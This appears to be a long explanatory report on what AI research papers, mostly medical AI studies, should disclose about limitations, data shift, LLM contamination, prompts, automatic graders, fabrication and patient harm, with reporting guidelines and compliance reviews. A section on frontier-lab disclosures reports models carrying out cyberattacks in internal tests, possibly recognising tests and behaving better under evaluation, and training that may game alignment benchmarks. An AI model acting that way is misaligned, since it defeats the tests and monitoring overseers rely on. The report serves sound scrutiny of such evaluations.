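These are individual cases, and famous failures may be unrepresentative. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 studies (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that had contributed no development data. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Because the changes varied so much, authors can't reliably predict a model's performance at a new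 hospital by subtracting 0.037 from their own result. The evidence is also narrow, since 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of the same two public US databases.

### What to report

Stanford would not have known from the phrase "may not generalise" that it needed to reset its thresholds, and a hospital with little sepsis would not have known to expect more false alerts. Readers also can't tell from the phrase whether a model failed elsewhere or was never tested elsewhere.

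More useful guidance comes from STANDING Together, an international programme on diversity in health datasets. Its 29 recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, present, include 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. They complement medical reporting guidelines, which cover the study as a whole. Together with the failures above, they suggest that authors should report:

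- where, when and from whom the data came, and any changes in equipment or medical practice during that time
- whom they excluded, which groups are missing, and how often an attribute such as ethnicity is "unknown"
- who labelled the outcome, and by what definition
- results for each site and subgroup, with intervals
- the results of external validation, or a plain statement that there was none
- the conditions under which nobody should use the model.

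STANDING Together recommends that authors choose in advance the subgroups that might fare worse, then also look for gaps they did not expect. Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If radiologists accepted 34 of 40 drafts for patients over 80, the rate is 85%, but its 95% interval runs from 71% to 93%, which includes the overall rate of 92%. The team should report the figure and say that it can't tell whether older patients get worse drafts. If details could identify or endanger patients, the recommendations favour reporting totals over individual records.

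More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to STANDING Together, and 194 voted in its first online round. This is good evidence that a wide range of people want the information. It is weaker evidence for each item, because removing an item online required a 75% vote against it, and no item was removed that way. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted items without much thought. They also say small teams may struggle to find the time and money to follow the recommendations, and they ask authors who can't follow one to explain why.

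A paper that reports "external validation" also needs to say where the external data came from. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of 213 studies reported external validation, but most of these had only tested on another public benchmark, such as the next year's edition of the one they trained on. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals were rare.

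When a model performs worse on new patients, authors can check whether differences between those patients and the development data explain the drop. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores outside patients by their similarity to the development data, and reports larger prediction errors for less similar patients. If a model does well on the similar patients and badly on the rest, a hospital can ask which kind of patient the hospital mostly treats.

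The X-ray team could write:

> We collected 400 scans at one city hospital between March and June 2025, all from adults who could stand. We excluded 31 scans that had no written report. Radiologists accepted 285 of 300 drafts (95%) for our newer scanner and 83 of 100 (83%) for our older one. We did no external validation. Hospitals should not use the model on children or bedside scans, and should first test it on scans of their own adult patients who can stand.

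### Shifts that nobody foresaw

Authors can't foresee every shift. Nobody who tested a pneumonia detector in 2018 could have allowed for COVID-19, and a company may change a hosted model without telling its users. Castro and colleagues accept that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

Authors can describe their data without foreseeing where their results will fail. If they report that their scans date from 2018, a doctor reading the paper in 2021 could see that the results might not hold for newer scans.

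Authors can also test the shifts they do consider plausible, often without new data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) resampled existing test sets to vary the rate of disease, the share of women and the mix of scanners. It did this to evaluate methods for detecting shift, but the same technique can show how a model's score would change. For a change in scanner mix, the X-ray team needs only arithmetic. A hospital using the two scanners equally should expect radiologists to accept about 89% of drafts, and one with only the older scanner should expect about 83% (interval 74% to 89%). Both estimates assume that nothing else differs.

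Resampling can't add scanners or patients that the test set lacks. *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for describing medical image datasets, treats shift as a measurable risk that should shape the evaluation from the start, not just a limitation to mention after the results. If the X-ray team expects hospitals to want to use the model on bedside scans, it should collect some before the test. Otherwise, it has to keep the warning.

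## What should a paper about a generative model disclose?

The X-ray team's drafting model is a generative model, meaning it produces new content, in this case text. The team built it on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Another company trained that LLM on data the team has never seen. The team therefore has several limitations to disclose that matter less, or not at all, for a detector of collapsed lungs.

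Papers seldom mention problems specific to LLMs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Evertz and others of 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one such problem, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems the study found.

### Test contamination and memorised text

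LLMs learn largely from the web, which contains exam questions, benchmarks and their answers. A model that met a test question in training may answer it from memory. If a share *c* of the questions is contaminated in this way, and the model gets all of those right, then its accuracy *a* on fresh questions is lower than its score *s*:

$$a = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With a score of 80% and a fifth of the questions contaminated, accuracy on fresh questions is 75%.

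Authors who use another company's model can rarely find out *c*, but they can compare the model's accuracy on questions published before its training data ends with its accuracy on questions published afterwards. Suppose a model answers 168 of 200 older questions correctly (84%) and 150 of 200 newer ones (75%). The 9-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points, so it is probably not chance, but the newer questions could be harder. The authors can check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either appeared. If the older model does equally well on both, contamination becomes the likelier explanation.

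Developers can also inflate a score by training a model on tasks that resemble the test, and a search for copied questions wouldn't detect this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises this problem with the alignment benchmarks that AI companies report, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. She finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

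Memorisation becomes a side effect when the text is private, because the model may repeat one patient's report to a stranger. To look for this, the X-ray team can give the model the first half of each of 1,000 training reports and see whether it completes the rest. If it never does, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.3%, though only for attempts of that kind. Somebody who wanted patients' details would choose prompts more cleverly. The team might report:

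> We removed names and dates from the reports before training. After training, we gave the model the first half of each of 1,000 training reports, and it completed three word for word. All three were stock descriptions of a normal scan. We did not try prompts designed to extract details about a patient.

### Prompts and repeated samples

Changing only the format of a prompt, the instruction a user gives the model, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to a result that Baltes and colleagues cite. Most format changes presumably matter far less, but a reader can't tell how much the format affected a paper's results if the researchers tried only one prompt.

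Reporting only the best of many prompts tends to overstate how well a model performs. Suppose the X-ray team had ten equally good prompts, each with a true acceptance rate of 90%, and tried each on a different 400 scans. The best score would average about 92% through luck alone. The team should choose its prompt on separate scans and run only that one on the test set. It should also say how many prompts it tried and how widely their scores varied. A paper that compares models should say whether the authors worked as hard on the rival model's prompt as on their own.

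Even with a fixed prompt, the output varies. An LLM writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It gives each possible next token *i* a score $z_i$, then picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Suppose the next word in a draft is either "no" or "small", followed by "collapsed lung", and the two words have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "no" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it writes "no" 88% of the time. A temperature near zero makes the top choice almost certain, but small rounding differences can still change the choice when the top scores are nearly equal.

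A paper should give the sampling temperature, the number of samples and how the authors combined them. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem and the authors count a problem as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. This may be a fair measure for computer programs, since a user can run all ten and keep one that works. It is less suitable for radiology reports, because a radiologist would have to read through the drafts to find a good one.

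The X-ray team could measure the variation directly:

> We generated five drafts for each of 100 scans at a temperature of 0.7. Radiologists accepted all five drafts for 84 scans, none for 3 and some for the other 13.

For about one scan in eight, whether the radiologist accepted the draft depended on which version the model generated, or on variation in the radiologist's own judgment. The team has 500 verdicts from only 100 patients, so its confidence interval has to account for the repeated verdicts on each patient.

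### Models that change or disappear

Many researchers use hosted models, which run on the servers of a company that can update or withdraw them. Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models change even when the version name stays the same, so a later run may give a different score.

Angermeir and others examined 85 software engineering papers from 2024 conferences. Eighteen of these used OpenAI's models and had released their materials. Only five of the 18 releases were complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Changes in the models or random sampling may explain some of those five failures. The other 13 failed because the released materials left something out, which better reporting would have prevented.

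At a minimum, authors should state the model's exact identifier, settings and dates of use, and save the raw outputs. If the model is withdrawn, nobody can rerun it, but other researchers can still use the saved outputs to check how the authors scored its answers. Baltes and colleagues also recommend testing an open LLM alongside the hosted one. Anyone can download an open model and keep an unchanged copy, so at least part of the study stays repeatable.

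NeurIPS accepts papers about closed models, but under its checklist item on reproducibility, a paper that contributes a new model must offer some way to access or rebuild it. Access may be limited, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. In another checklist item, NeurIPS asks authors which version of an existing model they used. Neither item specifies how long access must last. If a company withdraws a model in August, a paper submitted in May could be impossible to reproduce before the conference has accepted it.

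The X-ray team could write:

> We used the company's hosted model between 3 and 14 July 2025 and have published every prompt, setting and draft, with patients' details removed. The company has since announced that it will withdraw this version. We repeated the test with an open model, and radiologists accepted 341 of its 400 drafts (85%).

### Automatic graders

Radiologists' time is expensive, so the team might ask another LLM to grade the drafts. Baltes and colleagues describe a study by Lubos and others in which Llama-2, an LLM from 2023, judged the quality of software requirements. It agreed moderately with human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. Current models are far stronger, so those results don't show what graders can do now. But a study by Ahmed and others suggests a more general problem. Across six LLMs and ten labelling tasks, the models did badly on tasks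 where people often disagreed with each other. A grader may therefore be least reliable on the drafts that most need checking.

Authors can measure a grader's errors and correct for them. Let *q* be the share of all drafts that the grader passes, *t* the share of good drafts that it passes and *f* the share of bad ones. The true share of good drafts is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

The X-ray team can estimate *t* and *f* from the 400 drafts that radiologists have already judged. Suppose the grader passes 350 of the 368 accepted drafts (95%) and 13 of the 32 rejected ones (41%). If it then passes 80% of 2,000 drafts for a second hospital, the corrected acceptance rate is 72%.

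That figure is uncertain, because 32 bad drafts are too few to estimate *f* precisely. The 95% interval for *f* runs from 26% to 58%, and the corrected rate falls from 78% to 60% over that range. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors equally often at both hospitals. The paper should report the uncorrected 80%, the correction and the number of human judgements behind it. It should also name the grader and say whether it comes from the same company as the model it grades, since a grader may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

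### Fabricated content

An LLM produces likely text, which is not always true. The X-ray model might write "unchanged since the previous scan" about a patient who has never had one, because the phrase is common in reports. A paper should define what counts as fabricated and say who checked the output and against what.

A paper should also give the fabrication rate per report, not just per statement. If 1% of statements are fabricated and a report contains 12 statements, about 11% of reports contain at least one fabrication, assuming that fabrications occur independently. A hospital needs the per-report figure, and needs to know how many of the fabrications could have changed a patient's treatment.

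### What current guidance asks for

The guidelines by Baltes and 21 colleagues divide studies into seven types, such as those that use LLMs to label data, to judge quality or to stand in for human participants. For each type, the guidelines separate what authors must report from what they should report. Each guideline also includes advice for reviewers. The table compares the guidelines with the NeurIPS 2026 checklist.

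| Subject | Baltes and colleagues | NeurIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of LLMs | Declare the use and the LLM's role | Describe it if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the core method |
| Model | Report version, settings and changes made to it | State the version of any existing model |
| Prompts and logs | Document prompts and system design, and report records of sessions | No separate item |
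| Closed models | Include an open LLM for comparison | For a new model, give others some way to verify the results |
| Quality of LLM output | Check it against human judgement | No separate item |

The guidelines are based on discussion among experts, and the journal's reviewers suggested improvements. This process did not test whether the guidelines make studies easier to reproduce. They cover only text and only software engineering, although most of the advice would suit other fields. TRIPOD-LLM provides similar guidance for healthcare.

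Researchers disagree about how much of this to publish. Baltes and colleagues want fairly full disclosure of prompts, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. They contrast this with guidelines by Navarro and others for research on human-computer interaction, which let authors disclose a prompt according to how central it is to their claims and allow for authors' time and page limits. Page limits are a weak reason to omit prompts, since authors can put them in supplementary files. Privacy is a better reason. The X-ray team, for example, may be unable to publish its session records even with the names removed, because they contain patients' reports.

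NeurIPS doesn't require authors to declare LLMs that they used only for writing, editing or formatting. Its handbook extends the declaration requirement to agents, systems that use an LLM to carry out multi-step tasks. NeurIPS says authors should describe this use in the experimental setup but needn't document "basic code assistance". That exemption is hard to apply now that an agent can write a study's entire analysis. A sensible reading is that authors should declare the agent if a mistake in its code could change the result.

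### Model cards and system cards

NeurIPS also asks authors who release a model to document its training, licence and limitations in a structured template. The usual one is the model card, a short description of what the model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. With their major models, AI companies publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover safety tests and safeguards. Peer reviewers do not check system cards before publication, though some companies invite outside evaluators to contribute.

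Two evaluations of Anthropic's models from 2026 differ in how they treat limits. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR says plainly that the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do, and that it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone. It therefore relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also reports weaknesses it saw, including misread instructions and a poor choice of success measures in a research task.

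The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a summary by METR (2026) that relies more heavily on Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this, which readers need to judge how independent the assessment was.

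Both evaluations concentrate on capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a better source on side effects and also covers the company's unreleased models. In February, Anthropic had given a "very low" rating to the risk that one of its models with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report raised the rating to "low" because of recent security incidents. Three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Readers learn more from the change and its cause than from the rating alone.

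The report's chapter on misalignment, which means models acting against their developers' intentions, names four limitations:

- The models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- They may misbehave in particular situations, in ways that are harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

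These are proper limitations because each identifies a way the conclusion could be wrong. The third would undermine many of the tests at once, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. The list fills about two of the report's 186 pages, though an appendix adds limitations of the company's monitoring. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, and readers should treat its review as cautiously as the output of any other automatic grader.

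### How much companies disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and practices. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components. Companies also disclosed little about their training data, so authors who use these models cannot check for contamination.

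The 17-point fall overstates the decline. The index team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would be about 50, a fall of 8 points. Some individual changes are still too large to dismiss, such as drops of 37 points for Mistral and 29 for Meta. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained.

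Companies that publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let others run the models, scored higher on average than companies that don't. But DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights and scored only 32 and 26. Anyone can test a model with published weights without learning what went into it.

The scores also depend on how the team gathered its evidence. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled the other six with help from an AI agent, so it may have missed some disclosures. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025, that the scores were final by then, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, Gemini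 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 among its models. The developers of all three have since released newer models, and their disclosures may have changed.

### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure supports the company's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether Anthropic's disclosures supported its claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

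METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore temporary, because the main reason for it would not apply to more capable models.

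Jurkovic and colleagues found the reporting far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious fault, because a result of "low" is little reason to believe the risk is low if the methods would probably have produced it either way. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied, which someone reading only the public report could not have discovered.

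METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reporting in May, when it judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Outside review can also improve a document. After METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied a revised version in March, and METR expected the public version to follow it.

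Reviewers with greater access may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

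## What should a medical AI paper disclose, and do published studies disclose it?

Medicine has the most detailed rules on what an AI study should disclose. Health researchers already had reporting guidelines for the main types of study, such as CONSORT for randomised trials, and since 2020 they have extended many of these to AI. Authors choose a guideline mainly by study type.

| Guideline | Type of study | Current version |
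| --- | --- | --- |
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome | April 2024 |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Building, adapting or testing an LLM for healthcare | January 2025 |
| STARD-AI | Measuring how accurately an AI test detects a condition | September 2025 |
| CHART | Testing chatbots that give health advice | 2025 |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | 2024 (first version 2020) |
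| DECIDE-AI | Early use of an AI decision aid with real patients | May 2022 |
| SPIRIT-AI | The protocol, or advance plan, of a clinical trial | September 2020 |
| CONSORT-AI | The report of a randomised trial | September 2020 |

The two trial guidelines have the oldest current versions, and each supplements a general guideline. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 37 in the 2010 edition of CONSORT. A new edition of CONSORT came out in 2025, so authors now combine it with AI items written for the old one.

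Experts agree on the items through surveys and meetings. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that started with 65 candidate items and had two survey rounds. Of the people invited, 170 of 292 answered the first round and 200 of 395 the second. Items generally needed 70% of respondents to call them desirable or essential, but one on involving patients in the research got 69% and was kept after further discussion. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar consultation with more than 240 people.

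Like the surveys behind STANDING Together, these show what experts want to read, but not whether a guideline improves papers. Collins and colleagues also warn against using TRIPOD+AI to judge quality, because a paper can report every item and still describe a badly designed study.

### What the guidelines require

The table compares three of the guidelines on the subjects closest to limitations and side effects.

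| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CONSORT-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limitations | Limitations and their effects on bias, uncertainty and generalisability | Sources of bias, uncertainty and generalisability | In the core CONSORT list |
| Intended use | Purpose, users and place in patients' care | The same, plus the expertise users need | The same, plus how the output affected decisions |
| Data | Sources, dates, sites and how representative they are | Sources, devices, and who labelled the data | Which inputs were eligible, and what happened to poor ones |
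| Subgroups | Performance in key groups, with intervals | Bias and fairness assessments, if undertaken | No AI-specific item |
| Errors | No separate item | Error analysis, if undertaken | Error analysis, or the reason for not doing one |
| Patient harm | No separate item | Adverse events from the test | In the core CONSORT list |

TRIPOD+AI has the most useful wording on limitations because it requires authors to state each limitation and its effect. "Our sample was small" meets only half of that requirement. The X-ray team would also have to report that the interval around its 92% runs from 89% to 94%.

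Readers can better judge which limitations matter when a paper states the system's intended use. An occasional omission in an AI-drafted radiology report may be tolerable if radiologists check every draft, but it is much more dangerous if an emergency doctor relies on the draft at night because no radiologist is on duty. The DECIDE-AI checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025), is particularly thorough about intended use. It covers the condition, current practice, the intended patients and users, and the effect the developers hope to have on patients.

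STARD-AI requires authors to say whether the data came from routine care, a purpose-built collection or a public repository. They must also report how experienced the people who labelled the data were, and whether the labelling took place during normal care or afterwards. The 2024 version of CLAIM, whose criteria are listed in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* (2026), adds that authors should report how much the labellers disagreed, and whether training and test data were separated by patient or only by scan. Separating them only by scan can cause leakage, which, like other kinds of leakage, a reader can't detect from the score.

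TRIPOD+AI has stronger requirements on subgroups than the others. Besides reporting results for key groups, authors must describe known health inequalities and say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for everyone. Collins and colleagues add that including enough people from each group doesn't by itself make a model fair.

Because STARD-AI includes the words "if undertaken", a team that never looked at its errors can comply without mentioning them. CONSORT-AI requires teams that did no error analysis to explain why. Teams using STARD-AI would do well to follow the same rule.

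TRIPOD+AI has no item on harm to patients. This makes sense for a study that runs a model on old records, because the model can't have affected anyone's care. But even a complete report of such a study gives readers no information about harm.

### How an AI tool harms patients

A drug causes side effects by acting on the body, even when it works as intended, but an AI tool that reads X-rays does harm mainly through what people do, or fail to do, after seeing its output.

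If a draft report omits a collapsed lung, the patient may go home without treatment. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan or even chest drain. Software that sorts scans by urgency may delay care by putting a serious case at the back of the queue, and a chatbot may reassure someone who then waits a week to see a doctor.

Doctors can also rely on a tool too much and miss something they would have noticed on their own, so having them check its output removes only some of the errors. *Inequity in imaging* (2025), a statement from a committee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

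For harm that follows from an error, the steps multiply:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{acted on})$$

Suppose a model's draft reports miss a collapsed lung in 6 of every 1,000 scans, radiologists accept two thirds of those drafts, and a quarter of the patients affected get worse as a result. One patient per 1,000 scans is then harmed. If radiologists accepted only a third of the faulty drafts, the harm would halve without any change to the model. A paper that reports only the model's error rate omits how often radiologists accept faulty drafts and how often patients get worse as a result. This calculation also omits harm from correct output, such as unnecessary surgery on a harmless growth that the model correctly identified.

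These harms are harder to count than a rash, because a patient with a missed tumour may feel well until long after the study ends, and then go to a different hospital. Doctors working without AI miss tumours too, so researchers need a comparison group to know how many misses the tool added. The protocol *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) describes a planned review of trials that will count the tools' errors and separately compare adverse events between patients treated with and without AI. An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a participant during a study, whatever the cause.

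Researchers in some recent trials have decided in advance which harms to look for. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* (2026) is the protocol for a trial with patients having stomach or bowel surgery. The researchers plan to watch for patients who misunderstand the advice, become anxious, treat themselves wrongly or delay seeing a doctor. If a patient misreads the advice and suffers substantial clinical harm as a result, the researchers can count it as a serious adverse event and may suspend the part of the system responsible.

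The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026) is less cautious. It describes the tool as an extra safety measure and adverse events as likely to be rare and mostly due to patients' existing illnesses. This may be optimistic, since nurses could start checking less often on patients for whom the tool raises no alarm. But the trial can catch such problems through the regular meetings its four hospitals already hold on deaths and cardiac arrests. Anyone there who suspects the tool of causing harm can report it directly to the trial's safety board.

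Reports show that medical devices with machine learning have harmed patients. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 16% of 266 reports about such devices described harm to patients, and another 4% described near misses. A separate study found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices authorised in the United States. These figures can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices in the 266 reports had served or how many incidents went unreported. A trial can measure that rate if the researchers count the harms.

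### STARD-AI applied to the X-ray paper

The natural guideline for the original X-ray paper is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) present in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. If the team now wants to claim that its drafts detect collapsed lungs, it needs a diagnostic accuracy study, and STARD-AI applies.

The hospital uses the drafts in its normal work for 1,000 scans. A radiologist reads each draft next to the scan, then signs or corrects it. Within a day, two other radiologists read the scan without seeing the draft, and their verdict serves as the reference standard, the answer against which the team judges the drafts. The results are:

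| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft reports one | 34 | 12 |
| Draft does not | 6 | 948 |

The team could then fill in the main items like this:

| STARD-AI subject | What the team could write |
| --- | --- |
| Intended user | Qualified radiologists, who read the scan as well as the draft. |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists with 8 and 15 years' experience, who did not see the drafts. They disagreed on nine scans, and a third radiologist decided. |
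| Sample size | We needed 40 collapsed lungs to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within about 11 points. |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity was 85% (95% interval 71% to 93%) and specificity 98.8% (97.8% to 99.3%). |
| Errors | Five of the six missed collapsed lungs were small. |
| Fairness | Drafts missed 4 of 18 collapsed lungs in women and 2 of 22 in men. These numbers are too small to show whether the drafts are worse for women. |
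| Match with intended patients | 4% of our patients had a collapsed lung, the usual rate at this hospital. We included no children and no bedside scans. |
| External validation | None. |
| Adverse events | Radiologists accepted four of the six drafts that missed a collapsed lung. The hospital called all four patients back. One had got worse at home and needed a chest drain. |
| Limitations | The second reading let us call patients back within a day. Without it, more of them might have come to harm. |
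| Stored output | The hospital keeps every draft and signed report for inspection. |

A hospital learns more from the entry on adverse events than from the accuracy figures, because the entry records whether the errors harmed patients. But the entry is very imprecise, since one harmed patient in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 180. The study also has no comparison group, so the team can't tell whether radiologists working alone would have missed the same four collapsed lungs. The team would need a randomised trial to find out, and should report it under CONSORT-AI.

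A completed checklist can help reviewers find what is missing. One team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a study that analysed sound recordings. The limitations entry lists three paragraphs of the paper, but the entries for sample size, error analysis and adverse events are blank. Reviewers can ask about these subjects, though the paper may still cover them somewhere.

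### How far published studies comply

Studies usually report what an AI tool is for and what it produces, but much less often what went into it, which version they used and where it went wrong. Two reviews that checked randomised trials against CONSORT-AI found this pattern. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials published between September 2020 and September 2022. Most tested tools such as software that spots growths during a colonoscopy. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of generative AI trials, published up to April 2026, with 24,150 participants. All but one tested an LLM.

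| Share of reports that meet the item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| What the AI produces | 100% | 95% |
| How the output affected decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Which inputs were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| How the study handled poor inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
| Error analysis, or a reason for none | 77% | 36% |
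| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |

The two teams scored the trials differently, so the drop in the table does not necessarily mean that reporting got much worse. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Their 77% for error analysis corresponds to 50 of the 65 trials. If the item did not apply to 20 of those 50, then only 30 of the 45 trials it applied to, or 67%, met it. Ko and colleagues left out trials to which an item did not apply. They also split most items into several questions and gave credit only if a report answered every one that applied.

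That strict rule lowers the figures. When Ko and colleagues averaged the share of questions answered instead, the score for describing how the study acquired and selected its inputs rose from 12% to 46%, but the score for handling poor inputs rose only to 5%. Reporting of versions and access was poor under both methods. Ko and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, based on the official guidance, and nobody has validated them.

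Some of the low scores come from items that suit generative AI badly. CONSORT-AI was written with inputs such as medical images in mind, and a study can reject a blurred image by a fixed rule. It is much harder to define a poor-quality question from a patient, who may leave out the most important symptom. Ko and colleagues propose revising these items so that researchers state which languages the system accepts, what a question must contain and what users should not type in, such as details that identify a patient. Eight reports partly covered such privacy matters, and none covered them fully.

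Authors can answer the version item and still not identify the exact model, since "GPT-4", for example, has been the name of several models. An LLM's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives it. Only 20 of the 74 reports included the system prompt, and CONSORT-AI has no item on it.

The clearest gap in the generative AI trials is in reports of tools for patients and other laypeople. Only 6 of 38 explained how the output fed into decisions, compared with all 23 reports of tools for clinicians. The reporting item on "decision-making" is relevant even to a chatbot that explains glaucoma, because the item's guidance also covers the instructions users got for interpreting the output, which laypeople need more than doctors do.

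Other study types show similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies of LLMs in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM. Many described their data incompletely or omitted prompt details, and few discussed fairness or bias. Of eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026), none published its full prompts and only one cited a reporting guideline for LLMs.

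Total scores can hide the most serious omissions. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026) reviews studies of AI that looks for disease around dental implants. On average, the studies met 73% of CLAIM's criteria, and they consistently included a statement of limitations. But none had done external validation, and none gave patients' characteristics separately for the training and test data. Those two items probably matter more to a dentist than several of the others.

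That average is still higher than the one in *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, where 138 brain tumour studies from 2018 to 2021 met an average of 20 of CLAIM's 42 items. The difference is poor evidence of progress, because the reviews cover different specialties and CLAIM has changed in the meantime.

### How often trials report errors and harm

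Only 27 of the 74 generative AI reports met the item on errors. A report could also meet it by explaining why it had no error analysis, so fewer than 27 may have analysed errors.

Information about errors is often already missing from the trial protocol. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) examined 19 published trials and 21 protocols, and found that both lacked information on how researchers would identify and analyse errors. If a team never planned to record errors, it will have little to report about them, and a reviewer can't fix that by asking for more text.

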